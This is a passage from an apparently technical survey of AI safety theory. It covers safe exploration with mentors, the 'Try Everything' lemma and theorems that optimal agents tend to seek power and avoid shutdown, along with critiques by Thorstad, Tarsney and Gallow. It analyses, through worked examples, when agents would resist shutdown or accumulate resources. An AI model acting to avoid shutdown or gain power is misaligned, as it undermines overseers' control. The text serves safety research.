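The diameter can also be infinite when nothing is dangerous, for example if the agent starts in a state it can never return to. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves a regret bound for weakly communicating MDPs that uses only the diameter of the communicating part, plus a term for an early stage in which regret grows linearly. *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with the difference between the highest and lowest bias of the states, which is the total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state.

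An agent can learn slowly even when all its mistakes are repairable. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives the example of an agent that must type a password, one bit at a time, and starts again after each wrong attempt. With 20 bits there are about a million passwords, so an agent that guesses needs about 10 million steps on average. Yet the diameter is less than 40 steps, and a short program describes the environment. The number of states, about two million, does reflect the difficulty.

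### Recoverability

Leike's condition applies to general environments, where the agent never returns to the same history. An environment is recoverable if the damage from earlier behaviour fades over time. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy from the start, and another follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the optimal one. The difference between the values they can expect from step t onwards must go to zero as t grows.

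Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose a bad policy can always leave the agent ten steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 on every step. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, returning takes up 65 per cent of the remaining discount weight at every age, so the environment is not recoverable. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, returning takes up about 5 per cent at age 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at age one million. Leike notes that every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states, even if those states are hidden, is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

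He then proves that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment. The result requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the horizon become negligible compared with the agent's age. If some steps had no weight, the agent could waste them without lowering its discounted return. If the horizon grew in proportion to age, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

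By recoverability, the optimal value from the agent's history approaches the optimal value from any other policy's history of the same length. The agent almost attains this value, so after some step t₀ no competitor can expect more than ε above the agent's own normalised value. Leike shows that regret after m steps is then at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × (effective horizon at step m)

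With ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the regret bound after 100 million steps is about 1.1 million. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, regret per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by 0 forever, and a reward of 0.6 on every step. With γ = 0.9, the normalized discounted values are 0.65 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the first option and, after ten steps, forgoes a reward of 0.6 on every later step.

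### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Leike concluded in 2016 that an agent in an environment with traps cannot count on both becoming asymptotically optimal and avoiding the traps, because any trap might hide a large reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter turned this into a theorem about agents that must become optimal in every computable environment.

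Under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 on infinitely many steps, but it cannot repeatedly receive near-maximal rewards for almost all of its effective horizon. The assumption holds, for example, if no reward ever exceeds 0.99.

The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma, which concerns situations that a program can recognise from the history. If such a situation comes up infinitely often, then for every computable deterministic policy and every number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

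Consider a robot that keeps finding itself at the top of a staircase, and the plan of rolling forward:

1. Suppose the robot rolled forward one step from there exactly 100 times and then never again.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one until the 101st roll and gives a reward of 1 on every step after it. The robot never makes that roll, so its experience is the same in both environments.
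3. At every later visit to the stairs, the optimal value in this other environment is 1, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because of the No Heaven assumption.
4. The gap therefore fails to go to zero, and the robot is not strongly optimal. So it must roll forward one step infinitely often.
5. If it rolled forward two steps only finitely often, each later one-step roll would leave it one step short of permanent maximal reward in a similar environment. The same contradiction follows, and the argument extends to three steps, four steps and so on.

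The theorem applies to any event, such as the robot breaking. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that policy from that situation infinitely often. If each attempt breaks the robot with probability 0.01, the robot survives 100 attempts with probability 0.37 and 1,000 attempts with probability 0.00004. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

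For weakly optimal agents, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a version of the lemma in which the situation must recur on a positive share of all steps. A robot that reaches the stairs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could be weakly optimal and never roll down them. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma even where the No Heaven assumption fails, but they treat Thompson sampling as weakly optimal without proving that it is.

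### What "destroyed or incapacitated" means

The paper's title refers to the event "the agent gets destroyed", but the proof doesn't require a definition of destruction. It could mean that all the agent's future rewards are 0, or that its actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer to leave the choice open. They point out that one could even let a particular person decide whether the agent has been destroyed by reading the history at a computer terminal.

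"Incapacitated" means only that destruction has become inaccessible. The paper concedes that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. But it argues that for a person or an autopilot, losing every opportunity for self-destruction would mean losing a great deal of ordinary ability. A railing on the stairs would not be enough, because every other recurring opportunity would have to disappear too.

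The technical condition for "inaccessible" is weaker than it sounds, though. Suppose the robot's nth attempt at the stairs breaks it with probability 1/(100n²), perhaps because its engineers keep improving it. The total risk over all time is less than 2 per cent. These probabilities eventually fall below any fixed ε > 0, so if there are no other dangers, destruction counts as inaccessible even though every attempt carries some risk. An agent in a world that becomes safe quickly enough can therefore try everything and survive.

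The theorem also applies to desirable events. An asymptotically optimal agent will eventually make any given discovery unless the discovery becomes inaccessible, for example because the agent is destroyed first.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to somebody else

Cohen, Catt and Hutter respond with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action. At all other times it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

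Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both priors have finite entropy and give positive weight to the truth. Mentee defers with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by following the mentor for one step, two steps and so on, much as Inq's exploration probability depends on the expected information from its expeditions.

If the effective horizon is bounded, two results hold with probability 1:

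- The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of following the mentor's policy from the same history.

As with Inq, the total information to be gained is finite, so Mentee defers less and less and its predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. Its predictions about its own behaviour also become accurate, so if the mentor's policy were better than its own, Mentee would notice and switch.

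An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better, whereas Mentee can surpass a mediocre mentor. The mentor must be trustworthy, so the authors suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They also consider letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, which they think is better when the mentor can recognise the danger. In complex environments, however, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous.

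These guarantees do not make Mentee safe. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may still enter a trap while exploiting a false belief. Comparing it with the mentor would not reveal this failure, because the comparison starts from Mentee's own history, and a mentor who took over inside the trap would do badly too.

The researchers tested Mentee in AIXIjs, on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 on every step from then on. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The learning agents all used γ = 0.99 and planned six steps ahead. Mentee collected more reward, averaged over 20 runs, than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. The three agents without a mentor explored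 until they fell into traps, while Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

The experiment illustrates the theory but is not a severe test of it. The mentor knew where the traps were, while the competing agents had to discover them, and Mentee's prior included the mentor's exact policy. The comparison also did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided some traps without help.

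### Delegation and learnability

Kosoy's agent can also hand over single actions to an "advisor", but she measures its success from the first step. For each γ, regret is the optimal normalised value at the first step minus the normalised value of the agent's policy at that step. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1.

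A more patient agent loses less from a long period of learning. A thousand unrewarded steps take up 63 per cent of the discount weight at γ = 0.999, but only 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999999. An agent cannot escape a trap however patient it is, so the class with the two doors is not learnable.

| Criterion | Compared with | Starting from | What goes to its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | The best policy | The agent's current history | Time |
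| Mentee's guarantee | The mentor's policy | The agent's current history | Time |
| Sublinear regret | The best policy | The first step | The number of steps counted |
| Learnability | The best policy | The first step | The discount factor |

Kosoy's theorem covers finite MDPs and a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. An action enters a trap if it lowers the value the agent can attain in the limit as γ approaches 1, so a detour of a thousand steps is not a trap. The advisor must never take such an action, and in every state it must take a Blackwell-optimal action with probability above some fixed ε.

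The agent works much like Thompson sampling, but it discards hypotheses that have become too improbable, and before each action it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

In the two-door example, the advisor would never open the left door under one hypothesis and never open the right door under the other. Neither choice passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor opens the good door, so the agent loses nothing.

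Always delegating would not be enough in general. If no action is dangerous, an advisor who acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and an agent that always copied this advisor would never improve. Her agent's regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the typical number of delegations is at most proportional to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the effective horizon grows about ten thousandfold, while the regret bound falls by a factor of ten and the delegation bound rises by the same factor.

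The constants are large, however. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses and four actions, ε = 0.1, and Kosoy's measure of the loss from an ordinary mistake is 10. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, her worst-case bound on regret falls below 1 only when 1 − γ is about 10⁻¹⁵ or smaller. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is only 37 per cent. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They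 also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard theory, which leaves out catastrophes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, and both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than time. The paper's guarantee therefore counts falling into a trap as a loss, unlike Mentee's, but covers a narrower range of environments.

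### Is Bayes-optimality the better standard?

One response to the "Try Everything" lemma is to give up asymptotic optimality and ask only that the agent be Bayes-optimal. Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.8, and an untried button leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a trap with reward 0. If the agent gives the good case probability q, pressing the untried button is worth q and pressing the safe one is worth 0.8, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses the untried button only if q is above 0.8. Its discount factor makes no difference, because neither outcome can be reversed. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press the untried button even if q is one in a million, since otherwise its reward in the good case would stay 0.2 below the optimum forever.

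The Bayesian standard matches how people treat remote possibilities. One of the three researchers who proved the "curiosity" theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he worried he might be missing a great deal.

Cohen accepts much of this objection. He replies that a mentor is meant to help a Bayes-optimal agent, and Mentee is Bayes-optimal whenever it does not defer. We can infer little about how much an agent will explore from its Bayes-optimality alone, because almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, as the dogmatic priors show. The agent must still trade knowledge against safety, and a mentor can guide it to situations where the trade-off is less severe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to parents who arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not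 a neck.

With the two buttons, an agent with q = 0.79 stays safe for ever, while one with q = 0.81 takes a 19 per cent risk of permanent ruin. The agent cannot correct a bad prior before it acts, so the designer has to get the probability of disaster roughly right in advance or find another source of information, such as a mentor.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also objects that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible worlds, whereas a designer needs it to do well in the actual one. It argues that human intelligence probably comes with some guarantee for particular environments, since people evolved to gather berries and escape from lions, yet can also write software and design rockets. This evidence is weak, because evolution may have found a prior that suits the actual world. The overview's computational objection is harder to avoid. When there are traps, even approximating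 the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so a designer with a good prior may still be unable to compute what the agent should do.

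## How the discount factor changes the incentive to seek power

Suppose an agent can shut itself down for a single reward of b, or continue and receive c at every step from the next one on. As in the earlier choice between a windfall and a salary, continuing is worth γc/(1 − γ), so the agent continues if γ exceeds b/(b + c). For b = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.9 values continuing at 9 and shuts down, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at 99 and continues. A designer who wants the second agent to shut down must offer a reward of more than 99. An agent that maximises average reward would continue however large the single reward was.

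The designer can do this calculation only if the agent's rewards are known, but much of the debate about power-seeking concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves versions of it for finite MDPs. Some of the paper's theorems hold for every discount factor, but those that cover shutdown in general hold only for average reward.

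### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. They draw reward functions at random from some distribution and average the agent's optimal value over them:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (optimal value from s − reward of s)

The optimal value here is the ordinary discounted sum. The formula subtracts the reward of s because the agent is already in s and cannot influence that reward. The factor in front normalises the remaining sum, as in normalised value, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. POWER at γ = 1 means its limit as γ approaches 1.

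The table gives the POWER of three states when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Stay for ever | 1/2 |
| Free choice of two | Stay, or move to a second state and stay there | 2/3 |
| Restricted choice | Stay, or visit a second state that it must leave after one step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |

In the restricted case, let x be the reward of the current state and y that of the second state. If x is larger, the agent stays and receives x at every step. If y is larger, it alternates between the states and receives y, x, y, x, ..., which has a weighted average of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit the formula (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). The average of one uniform draw is 1/2 and the average of the larger of two is 2/3, so averaging the formula gives the entry in the table.

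At γ = 0 only the next step matters, so the restricted state has POWER 2/3, the same as the free choice. As γ rises to 1, the restricted state's POWER falls to 7/12, because the agent can be in the second state only half of the time.

POWER depends on which reward functions are considered likely. If the only possible reward function gives a reward of 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has POWER 1, the highest possible. Turner and colleagues also show that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a move that can be undone in one step changes POWER by at most 0.01, so a patient agent's large losses of POWER come from moves that are harder to undo.

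Empowerment, an older measure of power, depends on how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach in n steps. The user has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues give an environment where empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. POWER uses the agent's own discount factor, γ, and always has a limit as γ approaches 1.

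### Counting reward functions by permutation

In the main example of Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down. Each choice is final. Each room has an entrance, where the agent cannot stay, and two other states. The agent can stay in either of these two states in the right room, but in only one of them in the left room.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of corresponding states in the two rooms reverses this. The right room then offers every stream of rewards that the left room offered before, at the same times, so going right is strictly better. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many make going right strictly better as make going left strictly better.

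Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and their claims hold for every orbit. In some orbits, "most" can mean exactly half. The right room also has an option that the left room lacks, so right has a strict majority in at least one orbit.

The argument works for every γ from 0 to 1, because the copied routes take the same number of steps and discounting affects them equally. Turner and colleagues use it to prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions of rewards. Under somewhat stricter conditions, they prove that an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. They suggest that a robot crossing a room will therefore tend not to break a vase immediately, since that would reduce its options. They concede that real environments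 rarely have the exact symmetry these results require.

### Shutdown and average reward

The symmetry already fails for the choice between a room and shutdown. The agent reaches the shutdown state in one step but needs two to reach a state in a room where it can stay, so no rearrangement of rewards turns one route into the other. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by using average reward, which is unaffected by the steps along the way.

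A recurrent state distribution gives the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. In the two-room example, the agent can choose among six such distributions. It can stay in the shutdown state, in one state of the left room, or in either state of the right room. It can also alternate between the two states of either room. Alternating in the right room is never strictly best, because staying in the better of its two states gives at least as much average reward.

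Turner and colleagues prove that policies with the best average reward tend to end up in larger sets of these distributions. For the result to hold, the larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither may share states with the remaining distributions that could be uniquely best. It follows that, for any given state where the agent could stay for ever, the agent ends up elsewhere under most reward functions. If the agent can choose only among 1,000 such states, and their rewards all differ, each state is best in one out of every 1,000 ways of assigning those rewards to the states.

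A robot may still pause in a state like this on its way to another. But an agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so it has to avoid shutdown completely if its best long-run behaviour lies elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply this to a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left means immediate death. Every other direction leads to thousands of recurrent state distributions, so most reward functions favour another direction. These reward functions assign arbitrary rewards to screen configurations, and most do not resemble the game's actual score.

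### Why the shutdown result needs the limit

A small example shows how the count can reverse when γ is below 1. An agent can shut down, or it can pass through a corridor and then stay forever in one of two rooms. Including the starting point, there are five states. As in the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward at every step. The rewards 0, 0.8, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 can be assigned, one to each state, in 120 ways.

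For average reward, continuing is better if the better room has a higher reward than shutdown, which is true in 80 of the 120 arrangements. With γ = 0.5, the value of continuing is half the corridor's reward plus half the better room's reward. Shutdown is then better in 70 arrangements and continuing in 50. Four of the rewards are close together, so a better room adds little to the value of continuing, while a corridor with a reward of 0 reduces it a lot.

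For these rewards, every γ above 0.99 gives the same count as average reward. But no fixed discount factor below 1 does so for all reward functions, because shutdown again wins by 70 to 50 if the four higher rewards are close enough to 1. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that continuing is better rises gradually with γ, as 1/2 + γ/6. With nine rooms instead of two, it is 1/2 + 0.4γ, which is 0.7 at γ = 0.5 and 0.86 at γ = 0.9.

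Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ up to and including 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does for every γ close enough to 1. They leave open how the results about optimal actions carry over to these values of γ. They conjecture that for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

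Discounting affects the incentive to accumulate resources more than the incentive to stay switched on, because accumulation takes time. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 on every step, or spend 100 steps earning nothing and then earn 0.9 on every step. The second plan has normalised value 0.9 × γ¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 0.5 only for γ above about 0.994. Its value is 0.33 with γ = 0.99 and 0.81 with γ = 0.999.

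Even a very patient agent does not always take the action that leads to more POWER. In another example from Turner and colleagues, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. The claim that optimal agents seek POWER is therefore not true by definition.

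### Short-term and long-term POWER

The discount factor can change which of two states has more POWER. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that at γ = 0, POWER depends only on the number of possible next states, provided that rewards are independent and transitions are deterministic. With k next states and uniform rewards, POWER is k/(k + 1). At γ = 1, POWER depends on where the agent can end up.

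Suppose going down leads to a state with three possible next states, all of which lead to the same terminal state. Going up leads to a state with a single next state, from which the agent can choose between two terminal states. With uniform rewards, as γ rises from 0 to 1, the POWER of the state below falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the POWER of the state above rises from 1/2 to 2/3. They are equal at γ = 0.6, so going down gains more POWER when γ is below 0.6, and going up gains more when γ is above it.

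Turner gives an example of the same reversal in which the agent can also stay where it is. He proves that at γ = 1, staying put, if possible, leads to at least as much POWER as any other action. A perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting, so it already has every option it could reach by moving. Its actions can keep or reduce its POWER, but none can increase it in expectation. At γ = 1, "seeking POWER" therefore means avoiding losses, which fits resistance to shutdown better than the conjecture about accumulating resources.

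An agent may also give up POWER to achieve its goal. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. In one of his examples, a policy takes the action with the most POWER in one state and the action with the least in the next.

In a three-by-three grid, the differences in POWER between cells disappear as γ approaches 1. The agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and rewards are again uniform. At γ = 0, a corner has POWER 3/4, the middle of a side 4/5 and the centre 5/6. As γ approaches 1, all nine cells approach 9/10, because the agent can reach the best cell from anywhere and the time this takes no longer matters. In a maze, a very impatient agent has about the same POWER at any junction with the same number of exits, while a more patient agent has more POWER at junctions near the centre, from which it can reach the other cells quickly.

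### Does avoiding shutdown mean disempowering people?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not support the claim that AI systems will probably try to disempower humanity. That claim requires agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just agents that would find power useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

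In his view, an agent's resistance to shutdown explains why people cannot easily stop it if it is already trying to disempower them, but does not show that it would try in the first place. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which no one is disempowered. Several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Each can then bring about any possible order, so they all have complete power at once. But if agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot prevent it.

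Some experiments suggest that such conflict is common, at least in simple environments. Edouard Harris extended POWER to pairs of agents that move around a grid. His *Summary of the sequence* reports that agents with unrelated final goals tended to have conflicting instrumental goals by default. In one experiment, preventing the two agents from occupying the same cell brought the instrumental goals of short-sighted agents closer together but increased the conflict between far-sighted ones. These results support a link between patience and competition, but a small grid offers few of the opportunities for trade and cooperation that agents might have elsewhere.

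### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the same counting argument can show that most reward functions favour harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. The states correspond to harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so most reward functions favour entering it.

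If 998 dream states ("Dreamland") replace the shutdown state in the corridor example, and the agent can stay in any of them, it has 1,000 places to stay. For average reward, the best of these is in Dreamland in 99.8 per cent of arrangements. Thorstad argues that if the theorems predict behaviour, designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, the number of states should not matter, and the count is then weak evidence about ordinary shutdown too.

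Thorstad also states that most reward functions favour either room over shutdown at every discount factor. The theorem he cites does not support this, because the rooms contain no exact copy of the one-step route to shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result only for average reward. But the Dreamland argument works at every discount factor if the agent can stay in each dream state, because Dreamland then contains a step-by-step copy of the routes into the rooms.

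The objection works against any prediction that comes only from counting states, since a modeller can change the count by dividing one state into many. It is weaker if the agent's goal clearly distinguishes between the states. A goal about the outside world would distinguish many things the agent could do if it stayed on, but would probably give every dream state the same reward. However, this reason for expecting an agent to avoid shutdown depends on the kind of goal the agent has as well as on the number of states.

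### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own goals, not on rearranged versions of them. He considers someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these numbers favour a crime. We would not conclude that this person is harmless by luck, because upbringing and moral learning do not assign values at random. Thorstad expects that the values of an intelligent system with a reasonably good education would not be random either, even if its training is imperfect.

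Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their results describe what to expect without such information. They add that specifying a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may still be hard, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

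The disagreement is therefore mainly about how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad accepts that simple systems sometimes learn the wrong ones. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and, when keys were plentiful, ignored the chests. He doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand human instructions. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence because a system can describe the right action without taking it, and a single question doesn't test its behaviour over a long task.

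### When convergence predicts behaviour

Tarsney accepts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues rest on special assumptions about rewards and environments, and looks for a more general result. His agents have utilities over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree, so there is no discounting. He draws the utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

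Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. He compares positions in four ways.

| Position A has more power than position B if | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | More likely to choose A than B |
| A offers every lottery that B does, with room to improve each in any direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
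| A includes a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A includes such a copy, with room to improve each lottery in any direction | More likely to choose A than B |

Survival fits this scheme well because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, while a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. Information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

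In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but that Gallow argues disempowering humanity could remove options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. In his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, although he thinks there are fair objections to it.

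Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the agent makes a certain choice with probability above 1/N, where N is the number of choices. With 1,000 choices, a probability of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would count as a bias. He concludes that the agent would still be very unlikely to eliminate other agents. But small probabilities can add up over a large class of choices. If 900 of an agent's 1,000 options keep it switched on, it may be very likely to avoid shutdown even though no single option is likely.

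Tarsney also discusses Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its value trivial, since the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrifice is useful by definition. He replies that his results also show when agents will make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6 and a more powerful one would be worth 0.9, but trying to reach it fails with probability p and leaves the agent with 0. The agent tries if 0.9 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.6, that is, if p is less than one third.

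Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. In his example, an agent faces n possible outcomes. It can either eliminate one outcome and receive one of the others at random, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the second option gives the favoured outcome a probability of 1/4 and each of the others 1/12.

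An agent that is easy to please has utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other nine. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making a good outcome more likely gives it 11/12. An agent that is hard to please has utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other nine. It gets 1/4 by making the good outcome more likely but only 1/9 by eliminating a bad one. Which option a random agent probably prefers depends on which kind of agent is more common.

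The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a position would help with nearly every goal, so most agents would want it unless trying for it would mean giving up a lot or their present prospects are already very good. In a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, Tarsney thinks we can predict little from convergence. His argument doesn't establish how likely either situation is, and he takes no position on whether the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random.

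### Agents that are not optimal

All the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies, but real agents may not know their best options. They describe a fork where the left path leads to two end states and the right path to three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached by only one action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent maximizes average reward, the right path has POWER 3/4 and the left path 2/3. For an agent that has not found the two hidden actions, the right path offers only one end state and has a value of 1/2, so the left path is better. Such an agent can gain power by learning. Its average reward is 1/2 before it knows anything about the environment, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

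Turner's thesis extends the counting argument to retargetable decision procedures, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing parameters such as the reward function. Suppose an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and chooses the best one 80 per cent of the time and the second best otherwise. Averaged over all ways of assigning ten different rewards to those states, it still avoids shutdown 90 per cent of the time, so the argument does not require optimality. A program that always shuts down, whatever its rewards, is not retargetable. The thesis also proves that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. The extended argument still relies on counting parameter settings, so Thorstad's objection about permuted goals applies to it too.

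Training restricts which goals an agent may have. Thorstad lists *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) among the extensions of the original model. How much training helps depends on how the agent values situations it did not meet in training. Suppose training has given shutdown a reward of 0.95 per step, while n unfamiliar situations in which the agent could stay have independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises average reward chooses shutdown only if all n rewards are below 0.95. The probability of this is 60 per cent for n = 10 and 0.6 per cent for n = 100. If the agent gives all unfamiliar situations the same random reward, the probability is 95 per cent for any n.

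A lower discount factor can make shutdown attractive even when the unfamiliar rewards are independent. If reaching any of these situations takes 100 unrewarded steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 values each at no more than 0.37 and always chooses shutdown. With γ = 0.9999, the same delay reduces their value by only about 1 per cent, so the agent continues if at least one unfamiliar situation has a reward above about 0.96.

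## Agents built to care only about a limited future

Patient agents have more reason than impatient ones to avoid shutdown and accumulate resources. A designer might therefore try to make an agent safer by limiting its concern for the future. One way is to lower the discount factor, so that rewards lose weight more quickly the further away they are. Another is to divide time into episodes and have the agent count only the current episode's rewards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different limit, under which an agent has preferences only between lifetimes of equal length.

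| Method | What the agent disregards | What can still motivate it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting | Nothing completely, but later rewards count for much less | A large enough gain that comes soon enough |
| Episode boundary | Everything after the current episode | Any gain within the episode |
| Same-length preferences | How likely it is to have a long or a short life | Any gain for a given length of life |

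### Steep discounting

Suppose a plan is worth 1,000 times as much as the alternative but delivers its reward only after T years. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 halves the value of a reward for each year of delay, so it values the plan at 1,000 × 0.5ᵀ times the alternative. This multiple is greater than 1 when T is below 9.97, so the agent would choose the plan even if it took almost ten years. With a yearly factor of 0.1, it would wait up to three years.

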